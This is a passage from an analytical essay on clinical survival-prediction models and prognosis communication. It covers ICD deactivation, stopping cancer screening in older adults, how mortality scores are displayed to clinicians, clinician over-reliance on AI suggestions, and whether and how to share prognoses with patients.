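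### Replacing a defibrillator or switching it off

An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) monitors the heartbeat and gives the heart an electric shock if it detects a dangerous rhythm. Unlike screening, it can save a life on the day a surgeon implants it. Its value may fall later, when the person is dying of something a shock cannot fix. Shocks can be painful and lead to anxiety and depression. By preventing a sudden death, the device may also prolong a decline that the patient would not have chosen. When the battery runs down, the patient and doctor have to decide whether to replace the device. They can also switch off the shocks earlier.

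A survival curve does not describe what the remaining time will be like. *Toward Joint Prediction of a Longitudinal Marker and a Terminal Event* (Armbruster, Kramer and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that predicts survival and quality of life together. It was developed with data on 612 ICD recipients, with an average age of 59, from SCD-HeFT, a trial published in 2005. At regular intervals, the patients completed a questionnaire on how heart failure affected their lives, scored from 0 to 105, with higher scores meaning worse quality of life.

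The model works in six-month steps. It first estimates the chance that the patient will die in the next six months. If the patient survives, it estimates the questionnaire score at the end of that period and uses that score to estimate the risk of death in the next one. Each simulated future stops at death, whereas many older methods predict quality of life as if nobody could die. A doctor could show a patient dozens of these simulated futures to convey both the likely course and the uncertainty.

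Armbruster and colleagues illustrate the model with four invented patients. The first, a man of 50 with a good quality of life and a low risk of death, would have reason to keep the device and replace it when the battery runs out. For the other three, a woman of 42, a man of 80 and a woman of 91, they suggest that the predictions might prompt a discussion about switching the device off or not replacing it, citing the patients' "deteriorating quality of life".

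That reason does not fit the woman of 42. The model predicts that she will very probably live for more than six years. It also predicts that her quality of life will stay poor but stable, or improve a lot if she is more robust than average. Her profile is also unrealistic, because her blood sodium is 110, while the trial average was 139 with a standard deviation of about 3. The man of 50 has an equally implausible value of 167. The two oldest patients are far from the trial's average age, so the predictions for them are based on little data.

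A deeper limitation for this decision is that the model cannot estimate how long a patient would live without an ICD, because everyone in the data had a working one. The researchers also have no measure yet of how accurately it predicts survival and quality of life together. For now, the model's most defensible use would be to start a conversation about whether the patient wants the extra time the device offers at a certain quality of life.

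### What older adults say about stopping screening

Many older people are willing to stop cancer screening but reject life expectancy as the reason. Schoenborn, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Older Adults' Views and Communication Preferences About Cancer Screening Cessation*, interviewed 40 people aged 65 and over, 19 of whom had an estimated life expectancy of less than ten years. Participants were open to stopping, especially if a clinician they trusted advised it. But all but two objected to a published statement advising against screening people with limited life expectancy, often because they did not believe that doctors could predict life expectancy.

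Many of them found "you may not live long enough to benefit from this test" unnecessarily harsh and preferred "this test would not help you live longer". A larger survey, reported in I.M. Matters' *Discussion of stopping cancer screening may go best* (2018), gave similar results. The 881 respondents, all aged 65 or over, compared 13 explanations a doctor might give for stopping screening. They liked "your other health issues should take priority" best and getting no explanation least. Explanations that mentioned life expectancy were among the less popular.

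Surveys about bowel screening have found stronger resistance. In *Patient Attitudes Toward Individualized Recommendations to Stop Low-Value Colorectal Cancer Screening*, Piper, Maratt and colleagues (2018) surveyed 1,054 US veterans with a previous normal colonoscopy. Nearly a third (31.7%) thought it "not at all reasonable" to use a life expectancy calculator to decide when to stop screening, and 29.3% thought the calculator would be not at all accurate. When asked to imagine that they had serious health problems and their doctor saw little benefit in further screening, 28.7% said they would be not at all comfortable with stopping, while about 41% would be at least fairly comfortable. Most respondents (94%) were men, and all had previously accepted a colonoscopy, so they may value screening more than most people do.

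People with a short life expectancy have the most to gain from stopping colon cancer screening, but they do not seem more willing to stop than others. Brotzman, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2024), in *Acceptability of Guidelines to Stop Colon Cancer Screening by Estimated Life Expectancy*, analysed answers from about 1,300 Americans aged 50 and over. Stopping at 75 was unacceptable to 39.2% of those with less than ten years of estimated life expectancy and to 39.7% of the others.

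Explaining why screening should stop can increase support for stopping, at least in a hypothetical case. Schoenborn, Gollust and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of Messaging on Support for Breast Cancer Screening Cessation*, randomised 3,051 women aged 65 and over to read different messages, or none, about an imaginary 75-year-old with serious health problems. The messages cited guidelines, false positives and overdiagnosis (finding cancers that would never have caused harm). Some women read a news story and then, in a second survey soon afterwards, the same advice from the 75-year-old's doctor. Of these women, 47% thought she should stop having mammograms, compared with 18% of those who read no message. A single message from the doctor had a smaller effect, which had partly faded by the second survey. Of the women who read a message, 12% to 14% were extremely annoyed by it and 4% to 8% were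 extremely worried.

These messages were one-sided, so the trial measured persuasion more than understanding. An Australian study, *Randomized Trial of Information for Older Women*, used a fairer test, counting a choice as informed if a woman knew enough about screening and her intention matched her attitude to it, whether or not she wanted to stop. Among 376 women aged 70 to 74, 18.0% of those whose letter gave no reason for the end of screening invitations made an informed choice, compared with 32.6% of those given a written explanation and 40.5% of those shown an animation. Both trials used hypothetical situations, and neither recorded whether anyone later had a mammogram.

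### Sparing people useless tests

The main argument for using an individual estimate is that many people now have tests that are unlikely to help them. Schoenborn and colleagues cite US data showing that 42.8% of women with a life expectancy of less than ten years had breast screening. Schoenborn, Massare and colleagues' *Assessment of Clinician Decision-making on Cancer Screening Cessation in Older Adults* (2020), a study of 25 clinicians and 47 patients, found that screening decisions were not always conscious. When they were, they depended partly on patients' requests and clinicians' memories of past cases. An estimate could at least prompt the clinician and patient to consider whether screening is worthwhile.

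Critics can reply that a group estimate is a weak basis for calling a test useless to one person. A quarter of men like the 77-year-old live more than 11 years. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *How Should Predicted Life Expectancy Guide Cancer Screening Decisions for Older Adults?* (2021) describes a study suggesting that decisions about mammograms and prostate tests should be individual and not based on predicted life expectancy. But a doctor who ignores survival altogether leaves out the main reason the same test helps one person and harms another. The decision should take into account the estimate, the person's cancer risk and what they want.

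### Rationing by age or disability

Age counts heavily in these estimates. In the 2014 calculator, a man over 85 with none of the other risk factors still gets 9 points for age and sex, which gives him a median survival of 8.8 years. A strict ten-year rule would therefore exclude every man over 85 from screening.

But a fixed age limit is cruder than an individual survival estimate. According to *Cancer Screening Among Older Adults Above 75 Years of Age*, most guidelines in rich countries stop recommending screening after 75, largely because trials have usually excluded older people. A woman of 82 with no other risk factors has only 5 points and a median survival of 17.7 years. A limit at 75 would rule out screening for her. Her estimated survival is an argument for it, although the trials don't show how well screening works at her age.

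Stopping a test because it would probably do the person more harm than good is also different from rationing, which withholds something useful to save resources. The distinction depends on who makes the final decision. In England, routine invitations for breast and bowel screening ended in people's seventies, but older people could still request a test (von Wagner, Macedo and colleagues, *Continuing cancer screening later in life*, 2013). If an insurer used a survival estimate to refuse payment, a person who wanted the test would lose that choice.

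The disability objection is harder to answer. Without his difficulty walking, the 77-year-old man would have 8 points and a median survival of 10.3 years, just enough to pass the ten-year rule. The calculator gives the same 2 points to a man whose failing heart leaves him breathless and to a man who has used a wheelchair since an accident at 20. For the second man, whose disability has been stable for decades, the estimate may well be too low. But difficulty with walking or bathing is often a sign of decline, so leaving such questions out would make the estimates too high for people who are declining. A clinician can deal with this by asking why the person has difficulty before relying on the score.

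In screening decisions, disability matters only as evidence about how long someone will live. The ICD model goes further, because its developers treat a poor quality of life as a possible reason to stop protecting someone from sudden death. The 42-year-old's score of 75 reflects how much heart failure limits her life, but it does not measure whether she wants to go on living. If a clinician brings up switching off her device because of that score rather than anything she has said, she could reasonably hear it as a judgement that her life is not worth saving.

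### A prognosis nobody asked for

Someone who is told that a routine test is no longer worthwhile may learn for the first time that a doctor expects them to die within ten years. People may have a right not to know this, and a reminder system that drops them from the screening list could reveal it without any conversation.

Clinicians can often explain why they advise against a test without giving a prognosis. Nancy Schoenborn, a Johns Hopkins geriatrician who led several of these studies, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) that with reluctant patients she talks about how long a test takes to help and what side effects it may have. She also points out that a mammogram can lead to further tests, which take time and energy a patient might need for seeing a kidney doctor.

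Softer wording can be inaccurate, however. "This test would not help you live longer" is kinder than a remark about not living long enough, but it is too definite for someone with a small chance of benefit. A clinician could truthfully tell the 77-year-old man that the test is "very unlikely" to help him live longer, then let him decide whether to ask why.

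## What clinicians should be told

A doctor who opens a chart and finds a score has to decide quickly whether to act on it. Facts about the model as a whole, such as its AUC and where its training data came from, help a hospital decide whether to adopt it, and staff can look them up in the model's documentation. At the moment of use, the doctor needs facts about this prediction for this patient. An invented display for a woman of 38 with metastatic cancer might read:

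- Estimated risk of death within 90 days: 40%.
- Of past patients here with similar estimates, 41 in 100 died within 90 days.
- Calculated this morning. The latest albumin result is five weeks old.
- The training data included few patients under 40, so this estimate is less reliable for her.
- Purpose: to prompt a goals-of-care conversation. Nobody has tested this score for choosing treatment.

The display has to state the period a survival prediction covers, because the same patient can have a fairly low risk of dying within 90 days and a high risk of dying within a year.

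Two kinds of uncertainty are easy to confuse. If a patient has a predicted 40% risk of dying within 90 days, whether she will die in that time is uncertain. The 40% may also be wrong, for instance because the model's developers had data on few patients like her. A narrow range around the 40% would mean that they had plenty of data, but whether she will die within 90 days would be just as uncertain.

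Old or missing data can also distort an estimate without any visible sign. *Comparing Clinician Estimates versus a Statistical Tool for Predicting Risk of Death* describes a model at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York that predicts death within 45 days of admission. If a blood result the model uses is missing, the software fills in the median for the hospital's cancer inpatients, so the estimate is based partly on a typical patient's result. *A qualitative interview study investigating patient, health professional, and developer perspectives* (2026) suggests that displays could show users when important data are missing or out of date.

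The display should state the model's intended use because people soon think of other uses. *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users* describes a team that built a model to predict death during a hospital stay and agreed to use it to prompt early discussion of goals of care and palliative care. At a planning meeting, someone then asked whether staff could also use it for triage.

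### Flag, percentage or curve

Stanford's advance care planning tool shows a flag in the list of patients but not the predicted risk. Li, Smith and colleagues (2022) explain in *Using AI to Empower Collaborative Team Workflows* that they left out the number because they had not optimised the model for calibration and staff did not need an exact risk to start a conversation. A flag avoids false precision, but it looks the same for a patient just above the threshold as for one far above it. The hospital could also tell clinicians that 60% of flagged patients in an earlier test died within 12 months.

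Many Stanford doctors said they learned nothing new from the flags, yet they often had not had the conversations they knew were due. Li and colleagues concluded that a prediction was more useful as a prompt to act than as information. For a second tool, which warns of sudden deterioration, they rewrote the alert to include the risk (above 20%), the period (the next 6 to 18 hours) and whom to contact.

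Memorial Sloan Kettering shows clinicians a risk category, a percentage and suggested orders, including pain management, hospice education and a social work consultation. Showing the percentage is defensible because the model was well calibrated there. The suggested orders save time, but they also put hospice on the screen before anyone has asked what the patient wants.

Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*, compared ways of presenting survival predictions in an experiment with 51 oncologists. Each oncologist estimated the survival of three invented patients with advanced lung cancer, then saw a prediction from an imaginary algorithm and estimated again. An estimate counted as accurate if it was within a third of a benchmark adapted from a published index. Initially, 55% of estimates were accurate.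 This rose by 27 percentage points when the prediction gave a range in months, and by 33 points when it also compared the patient with the oncologist's other patients. With the comparison alone, it rose by 2 points (95% confidence interval −11 to 15).

The experiment shows that oncologists will adopt a good prediction, but it didn't test whether they would reject a bad one, because the range always centred on the benchmark. The paper suggests that explainable algorithms and absolute figures may have more influence on decisions. The experiment gives little support for this, because the oncologists' recommendations about advance care planning and palliative care hardly changed and none of them saw an explanation.

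A survival curve would be useful for more decisions than a flag or a single percentage. But the far end of the curve looks as reliable as the beginning, even though it is usually based on far fewer patients.

### Why contributing factors are not causes

Some displays list the factors that raised or lowered a score. These factors explain the score, but clinicians can easily mistake them for reasons the patient may die. In the Memorial Sloan Kettering model, for example, recent unplanned admissions help predict death, but refusing to admit a sick patient could kill her even though it would keep her count of admissions down.

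That model is a logistic regression, which has the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

where *p* is the risk of death and each *x* is one fact about the patient. The coefficient b₁ compares two patients who differ by one unit in x₁ and match on every other input. It does not predict what would happen if a doctor changed x₁. Sometimes such a change is not even possible on its own. The model's main inputs include sodium, chloride and the anion gap, which laboratories calculate partly from sodium and chloride. If a patient's sodium rises, the gap or another of these values must change too.

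The hospital's paper calls inputs that lower the predicted risk "protective", which suggests that they reduce the patient's actual risk. "Associated with a lower predicted risk" is clumsier but correct.

A list of the factors behind a prediction is still useful for finding mistakes. Stanford's deterioration tool shows how much each measurement contributed, so staff can check whether a wrong or outdated value produced a prediction that seems far from their own judgement.

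### Following a wrong prediction

The clearest evidence on over-reliance comes from mammography. *Augmentation or erosion* (2026) reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

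The study used a simulated system, and reading an image is a different task from judging a prognosis, so the size of the effect may differ for survival predictions. But a doctor may have less chance to learn from a wrong survival prediction than from a misread mammogram. A biopsy can reveal the misreading within weeks, while an error in a prognosis may take months to appear, or may never appear if treatment stops.

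Clinicians can also trust a tool too little. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 57 studies, found over-reliance or related biases in ten of them, while others described clinicians who dismissed alerts. In some studies, trust collapsed after clinicians saw errors, even though the tool was performing as well as expected. Mortality alerts carry a particular risk of this, since more than half of the patients flagged at City of Hope lived past 90 days. Clinicians who know the expected error rate beforehand have less reason to treat each survivor as proof that the tool has failed.

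### When the clinician and the model disagree

*Looking Beyond Mortality Prediction* compares a mortality tool with the judgement of 20 primary care doctors in Boston. The tool combined eight models and rated a patient as high risk if any of them put the chance of death within a year at 50% or more. The doctors, who did not see the ratings, reviewed a list of their own patients and said whether each one needed a serious illness conversation.

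| Doctor's view | Tool: high risk | Tool: low risk |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation needed | 123 | 56 |
| Conversation not needed now | 22 | 83 |

The doctors and the tool agreed on 206 of the 284 patients (73%). The paper reports substantial agreement, with a coefficient of 0.64 after correcting for chance, but the standard formula gives only about 0.46 from the counts in the table. The researchers also chose the patients so that about half were high-risk, and only 20 of the 66 doctors they invited took part, so agreement in ordinary practice could be quite different.

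Of the 22 patients whom only the tool picked out, doctors described 14 as stable or fairly robust. Two already had palliative care, two had left the doctor's care, and for one, the doctor thought the conversation would be too hard emotionally. Doctors gave no reason for the other three. The paper calls all 22 "false positives", but the study did not follow patients to see who died. The 56 patients whom only the doctors picked out are a bigger concern, because a clinic that relied on the tool alone would miss nearly a third of the people whose doctors thought they needed a conversation. The list was also out of date, as eight of the original 312 patients had already died.

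For 911 newly admitted patients in the Memorial Sloan Kettering study, the model predicted death within 45 days better than the staff did (AUC 0.83 against 0.75). Combining the two estimates did slightly better (0.85), so the staff had noticed something that was missing from the model's data.

However, these doctors overestimated the risk of death, unlike the optimistic doctors in many other studies. After the researchers allowed for the model's own estimate and other characteristics, the doctors' estimates were 6 percentage points higher for African American patients and 8 points higher for Asian American patients than for White patients. They were also 7 points higher for patients whose main language was not English. Some of these patients may have been sicker than their records suggested, but bias is an obvious alternative explanation.

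A clinician's opinion adds most when it is independent of the score. Hospitals could ask clinicians to write down their own estimate before they see the score, as the oncologists in the lung cancer experiment did. If the estimate and the score differ, the clinician can check the data for errors and consider what the record leaves out.

How much a disagreement between the doctor and the tool matters depends on the decision. A prediction from either one that a patient is likely to die soon might be enough reason to offer a conversation. In Boston, that would have meant offering conversations to 201 patients instead of the 145 identified by the tool. Doctors may not have time for this, since they rated a conversation as highly feasible for only 29% of the patients on whom they and the tool agreed. Even agreement that a patient will probably die soon is not enough to justify stopping treatment,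 because the treatment may still help.

### What clinicians want and fear

For *Multidisciplinary clinician perceptions on utility of a machine learning tool (ALERT)* (2025), Krishnamurthy, Besculides and colleagues interviewed 19 cancer doctors, nurses and social workers in New York before the launch of a tool that predicts death within six months. The clinicians hoped it would lead to earlier conversations and temper oncologists' optimism. They wanted evidence of its accuracy and asked how it would keep up with new treatments. Many feared that a badly explained prediction would distress patients. One oncologist welcomed data that could help explain to families "why not offering chemotherapy is reasonable", but a mortality score cannot support that use by itself.

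Some clinicians expect far more certainty than any model can give. *Perspectives of family medicine residents on artificial intelligence for survival estimation* (Postill, Dent and colleagues, 2025) reports how 18 trainee family doctors in Canada responded to an imaginary tool that could accurately predict how many weeks a patient had left. The trainees said they would take its output with a "grain of salt", yet one looked forward to a "deadline" that would let everyone accept that "this is the week it's going to happen". Describing the tool as accurate invited such answers, but a busy doctor could read a real prediction the same way. Many trainees also assumed that all AI was "like ChatGPT", and they wanted training, for example with simulated cases.

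*Exploring Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on AI in Palliative Care* (Nwosu, 2025) reports a similar wish for training among six staff at an English hospice, none of whom had received any. They were also concerned about confidentiality, bias and the loss of human contact. In *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI* (2026), a few cancer staff had already seen colleagues accept an AI tool's output over their own assessment. These studies are small, and most participants were discussing tools they had never used, so the findings are more useful for identifying worries than for estimating how common each one is.

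### Finding ethical problems through disagreement

Cagliero, Deuitch and colleagues used interviews more systematically, to look for ethical problems in Stanford's planning tool before they caused harm. Danton Char, one of the researchers, explains the reasoning in *Development of a Method for Identifying Ethical Considerations Arising from Healthcare AI*. Designing a tool involves a series of decisions, and how people would make each one reflects their values. The researchers therefore identify everyone the tool affects and ask how they would decide. They expect ethical problems where the answers conflict, and call these disagreements "values collisions".

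The team interviewed 17 designers, clinicians, administrators and patients, and found five such collisions:

- how to introduce the prediction into care near the end of life
- who should receive it
- how to weigh its benefits against its harms
- whether the designers have a duty to put patients' and clinicians' interests first
- whether to protect early research from outside pressure, such as news coverage.

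One interviewee described a request to predict which patients would die within 24 hours, so that the hospital could place them under observation without formally admitting them, because "if they die in Obs, they don't count as a death". The interviewee was disgusted. Perfectly accurate predictions would only have helped the hospital keep more deaths out of its count.

In response to the interviews, the designers looked at other ways of fitting the tool into care and made clear that they had evaluated it only for identifying people who needed advance care planning. They also decided to shield the research from scrutiny until they had finished studying outcomes. This decision is debatable because outside scrutiny can uncover misuse.

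The method reveals disagreements but does not settle them, and it can miss a harm that everyone interviewed accepts or overlooks. Char says it is still an open question whether the method's recommendations lead to action and whether they help patients.

### Who may see the score

Stanford shows its model's flag to the whole care team. Li and colleagues found that staff who were not doctors often felt unable to act when a doctor disagreed with them, and hoped that a shared flag would change this. Staff other than doctors contributed to 42% of the conversations that were completed and recorded. Occupational therapists, for example, could ask which abilities mattered most to a patient, but only doctors were to discuss prognosis.

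A nurse practitioner in Krishnamurthy and colleagues' study wanted other specialties to receive alerts too. She recalled a vascular surgeon who planned to amputate the limb of a man with a very limited prognosis from cancer, and thought an alert might have prompted the surgeon to call the oncologist. An alert might also lead a surgeon to refuse an operation that would relieve pain. Sending the surgeon a request to call the oncologist, without a score, would keep most of the benefit, but it would not keep the prediction secret because colleagues soon learn what triggers such requests.

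The case for access is weaker outside the care team. Maryland Today's *AI Can Aid in End-of-Life Care Decisions, But Can’t Replace Human Teams* reports that the palliative care staff who told Hamer and colleagues they feared misuse by insurers were thinking partly of hospice. Medicare limits hospice coverage to patients expected to live six months or less, so overestimating survival could do harm there. A sensible rule would limit access to people who need the score for its stated purpose and require a new evaluation before anyone uses it for another purpose.

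### Who answers for the decision

Memorial Sloan Kettering leaves clinicians free to follow or ignore the model, so they are responsible for that choice. A clinician cannot justify stopping treatment by citing a high score, or excuse failing to talk to a patient who is plainly dying by citing the lack of an alert. But it is unfair to hold a doctor responsible for a missing blood result that the software filled in without indicating that it had. The hospital is responsible for what the display leaves out, for the threshold and for having enough staff to respond. Developers are responsible for the accuracy of what they report about the model.

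*The PALLI-AI Framework*, a 2026 checklist for AI tools in palliative care, covers who acts on an alert and who is responsible for a false positive. Hospitals should also decide who is responsible for patients the tool fails to flag, and for those it flags but nobody speaks to. Stanford aimed for a recorded conversation in only 10% of flagged hospital stays because staff time was short. Some conversations went unrecorded and others would have been inappropriate, but the hospital had still identified many people who may have needed a conversation and did not get one.

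Stanford expected staff to respond to a flag whether or not they agreed with the prediction. That is reasonable when the response is to offer a conversation, which the patient can decline. If the same rule applied to treatment, doctors would have to answer for decisions they had not really made. Hospitals that ask for written reasons should ask for them whether a doctor follows a score or overrides it. If only overriding takes extra paperwork, tired doctors will tend to follow the score.

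## What patients should be told

A clinician who acts on a score has to decide separately whether to share the estimate with the patient and whether to mention the model. A doctor can tell a woman that she probably has months rather than years to live without mentioning software. The doctor can also leave out the estimate but tell her that software prompted the conversation.

### For and against sharing the estimate

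People plan according to how long they expect to live. A man who thinks he has four years may put off making a will or visiting his brother, and may accept harsh treatment that he would refuse if he expected to live four months. *Expectations of outcomes in patients with colorectal cancer* (2018) describes a study in which patients expected to survive a median of 44 months but survived 30. It also cites research in which the patients who expected to live longest were more likely to have treatment that might extend life, rather than supportive care alone. Some of them were probably fitter, and so had good reason to be optimistic and to have the treatment. But a patient who chooses chemotherapy because they misunderstand their prognosis has not made an informed choice.

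Many patients don't get a frank estimate of their survival even when they ask for one. *Staging prognostic discussions about glioblastoma* (2026), a paper on an aggressive brain cancer, cites a study in which doctors said they would give a frank estimate only 37% of the time if a patient with cancer requested one. It also cites an observational study in which oncologists most often raised a poor prognosis while recommending treatment, to persuade patients who were resisting. A computed percentage could add to that pressure, which is a reason to discuss the estimate before making a recommendation.

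The case against disclosure is that it may cause distress and take away hope. *Accurate prognostic awareness is associated with increased emotional distress in Latino patients* covers 201 people with advanced cancer who were receiving palliative care in Puente Alto, Chile. The 51% who knew that their cancer was incurable had more distress or depression than the others, even after adjustment for other characteristics. But the study surveyed patients only once, so it cannot show that knowing caused the distress. Depression may also make people more likely to believe that their cancer is incurable.

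Patients can be distressed whether or not they know their prognosis. *What outcomes do studies use to measure the impact of prognostication* (2023) includes a relative's description of a man who knew his prognosis and became depressed in his final week. It also found that uncertainty troubled some patients who did not know theirs. Many patients and relatives who knew that time was short still needed hope, and felt that doctors should break the news in a way that preserved it. A patient who no longer hopes for a cure may hope to attend a wedding or to be free of pain.

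Model errors add to the possible harm. A patient who spends three months preparing to die and then lives for two years has suffered because of a wrong prediction.

### Trials of improving patients' understanding

*Prognostic understanding interventions in patients with advanced cancer* (Dong, Tao and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 13 studies with 1,780 patients. Most of the methods tested did not improve patients' understanding of their prognosis. The table shows the six trials with more than 90 patients.

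| What patients received | Patients | Effect on understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Booklet and recording, which trained oncologists also used in consultations | 207 | Improved |
| Early palliative care for lung cancer | 151 | After 12 weeks, 22% thought their cancer was curable, against 40% of the control group |
| Talks with a nurse about future care, adapted to the patient's readiness | 460 | About twice the odds of an accurate understanding two to five months before death |
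| Booklet and videos, with optional survival figures | 186 | No overall difference |
| Booklet and recording from a nurse | 92 | No difference |
| Palliative care from oncology nurses | 457 | No difference |

Dong and colleagues conclude that talking to patients works better than just giving them material. Conversation was part of all five studies that found an improvement, but it was also part of at least four that did not. Two of those four had only 33 and 22 patients, too few to detect a modest effect. In the largest of the four, nurses encouraged patients to talk to their oncologists but did not explicitly address prognosis. The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The reviewers rated ten of the 13 studies at high risk of bias.

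Patients with pancreatic cancer who could see the optional survival figures estimated their own survival more realistically, but those with colorectal cancer tended to make more optimistic estimates. The reviewers point out that 10% to 20% of people with advanced colorectal cancer live beyond five years, so some patients may have focused on that possibility. Subgroup results like these can easily be due to chance. Still, a doctor who has given a patient an accurate figure should check how the patient understood it.

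These trials are only indirect evidence on survival models. They mostly tested whether patients knew their illness was incurable, and none gave patients an estimate computed from their own records. The review doesn't report effects on distress. The conversation guide used in Pennsylvania eased anxiety and depression in its own trial, but that trial tested a structured conversation, so it cannot show how patients would react to a percentage.

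### The right not to know

*Improving communication of prognostic uncertainty in advanced illness* (Etkind, Weetman and colleagues, 2026), a review of 205 studies, reports that most patients want honest information about an uncertain prognosis, but some don't want to know. A few of the studies suggested that older people, anxious people and those with less education were less likely to want a prognosis. The reviewers warn against acting on such patterns, partly because clinicians and relatives can misjudge what a patient wants. In Takvorian and colleagues' trial, one in eight of the patients who answered the questionnaire did not want "all the details".

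Respect for autonomy supports both the right to be told and the right not to know, because the patient decides what to hear. The right not to know has limits. Someone choosing between chemotherapy and comfort care needs to know that the chemotherapy cannot cure them in order to make a meaningful choice. They can make that choice without hearing a model's estimate that their risk of dying within 90 days is 40%.

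A clinician can ask patients whether they want to know how long they may have, but a patient who is suddenly asked this will probably guess that the news is bad. Clinics can reduce this problem by asking everyone with a serious illness early on, before any survival score prompts the question. They should ask again later, because people change their minds.

Participants in *Head and neck cancer patients’ preferences for individualized prognostic information* (2020) wanted doctors to explore each patient's needs first, and to withhold the prognosis if the patient wasn't ready. One suggested that the doctor consider, "Can the patient handle the news at that time?" Asking the patient directly is safer than leaving that judgement to the doctor, who may be looking for a reason to avoid a hard conversation.

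Etkind and colleagues describe the "ask-tell-ask" method, in which the clinician asks what the patient already knows, gives some information, and checks what the patient has understood. The clinician can also ask how much detail the patient wants. Van de Water, Kuijper and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of a prediction tool and communication skills training on communication*, give the example of offering either a general description of the chances of survival or precise numbers.

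Van de Water and colleagues gave 31 Dutch cancer clinicians a survival prediction tool and training in how to discuss its results. The clinicians spoke to actors playing patients before and after the training, and their information about treatment outcomes became more precise overall. They became more precise about survival when the cancer was curable, but when it was incurable, the clear improvement was in information about side effects. Clinicians may find it harder to be precise about survival when the news is worse. The actors were told not to be too emotional, so real conversations may be harder still.

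De Panfilis, Peruselli and colleagues (2023), in *AI-based clinical decision-making systems in palliative medicine*, ask whether patients should be able to opt out of having a model score them. This is different from declining to hear the result. A patient who opts out of scoring might not be offered a conversation that a high score would have prompted, so the clinic would need another way to reach them.

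### How patients reacted to a survival report

For *Study of Patient and Physician Attitudes Toward Automated Prognostic Models* (2023), Hildebrand, Chang and colleagues interviewed 15 patients with metastatic cancer, five relatives and ten oncologists at Stanford. Each participant saw an anonymised report that a tested survival model had produced for another patient, with a predicted survival curve and a list of the factors that influenced it. Every patient and physician who completed the interview wanted the option of using the model in their own care or practice. Patients wanted to know if their doctors were using it. Some reacted badly to the median survival figure.

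Patients who want the option of seeing a prediction may not want to see it. The report was also about someone else, and a person may be calm about a stranger's survival curve but not about their own. The patients generally said they would trust the model's results completely if their physician presented them. No survival model is accurate enough to justify that much trust, so the doctor is responsible for explaining how wrong the estimate could be.

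Other patients have been more sceptical. In *Machine learning-assisted prognosis prediction and surgical decision-making for glioblastoma* (2026), 12 of 13 patients had at least one concern about using a model to predict prognosis, and eight feared it would make mistakes. Some said that only God knows when a person will die. One patient could imagine losing trust in a surgeon who relied too heavily on the model. A doctor who shares a prediction should therefore say whether they agree with it and why.

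### Giving a range

A median is easy to mistake for a deadline, which may be why some of the Stanford patients disliked it. A range makes it clearer that people with the same outlook can live for very different lengths of time. For the group with a median survival of 12 months in the earlier example, a doctor might say:

"If I had 100 patients in your situation, I would expect about half of them to live for between six months and two years. About ten might die within two months, and about ten might live for more than three or four years. I can't tell you where you will be in that group."

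Even a range of survival times can upset people. *The Effect of Prognostic Communication on Patient Outcomes in Palliative Cancer Care* (2020) includes a survey about presenting survival as three scenarios, one of them a worst case. Women were more likely than men to agree that the scenarios helped with planning and to find the worst case upsetting. People aged 50 or under found it upsetting more often than those aged 70 or over. The doctor can start with the middle of the range and ask whether the patient wants to hear about the extremes.

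Patients also differ in how they want to see the figures. All 15 patients in four of the head and neck cancer focus groups preferred a spoken explanation with a chart to one without, and the pie chart was the most popular. Etkind and colleagues found a study in which patients preferred words to diagrams. Describing the same result in terms of both survival and death also helps, for example by saying that 70 out of 100 people will be alive at a given time and 30 will have died.

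A survival estimate goes out of date as the patient lives on. In the Dutch study *Exploring Cancer Survivor Needs and Preferences for Communicating Personalized Cancer Statistics* (2021), most participants wanted personalised survival rates, including conditional rates, which give the chance of living longer for someone who has already survived a certain time. The participants were cancer survivors, for whom such figures are often encouraging, but conditional rates matter in serious illness too. A patient who was told "about a year" and is alive 12 months later may think their time is up, although many people in that position will live for another year or more.

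### Bentham's calculus and the dying patient

*Breaking bad news in the era of artificial intelligence and algorithmic medicine* (2022) assesses whether disclosure is right by weighing the happiness and suffering it causes. It uses the "felicific calculus" of the utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham, which considers seven aspects of the pleasure or pain an act produces. The paper applies this method to telling a patient that death is close and almost certain, with scores from −1 for the most pain to 1 for the most pleasure.

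| Aspect of the pleasure or pain | Score |
|---|---|
| Intensity (how strong it is) | −0.9 |
| Duration (how long it lasts) | 0 |
| Certainty (how likely it is) | 0 or below |
| Propinquity (how soon it comes) | 0 or below |
| Fecundity and purity (whether it leads to more of the same feeling or to the opposite) | −1 |
| Extent (how many people it affects) | 1, multiplied in proportion to the number of people |

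All the scores except the last concern mainly the patient, and they add up to −1.9 or less. The paper nevertheless concludes that disclosure is justified, because it spares relatives the shock of an unexpected death and the worse grief that can follow. If each person who benefits adds 1, the total for *n* people is at most

*n* − 1.9.

Taken literally, this makes it wrong to tell a patient with one close relative but possibly right to tell a patient with two. The paper calls its scores mainly illustrative and acknowledges that the conclusion might not hold for people without close relationships. But the problem remains even without the scores, because a person's claim to be told that they are dying should not depend on the size of their family. And if disclosure hurts the patient and helps the relatives, the calculation favours telling only the relatives.

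The scores also leave out much of what happens if the doctor says nothing. The paper describes a patient who grows bewildered and anxious as their health declines and loses trust in the doctor. Disclosure can prevent this suffering, which should count as a reason to disclose for the patient's own sake. The analysis also assumes that the news is a negative experience for the patient, although some people are relieved to hear it or use the time to do what matters to them.

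Most survival predictions are far less certain than the paper's example. The paper acknowledges that distress over a prediction that turns out to be wrong is simply harmful. Its argument therefore gives little support for telling a patient who hasn't asked that a model estimates their risk of death at 40%.

### Whether to mention the model

In *Patients aren't being told about the AI systems advising their care*, Robbins and Brodwin (2020) reported for the news site STAT that prominent hospitals often did not tell patients about these tools. According to the article, doctors, hospital executives and developers saw little value in raising the subject. They worried that it would distract from practical steps the patient could take, and stressed that doctors still made the decisions.

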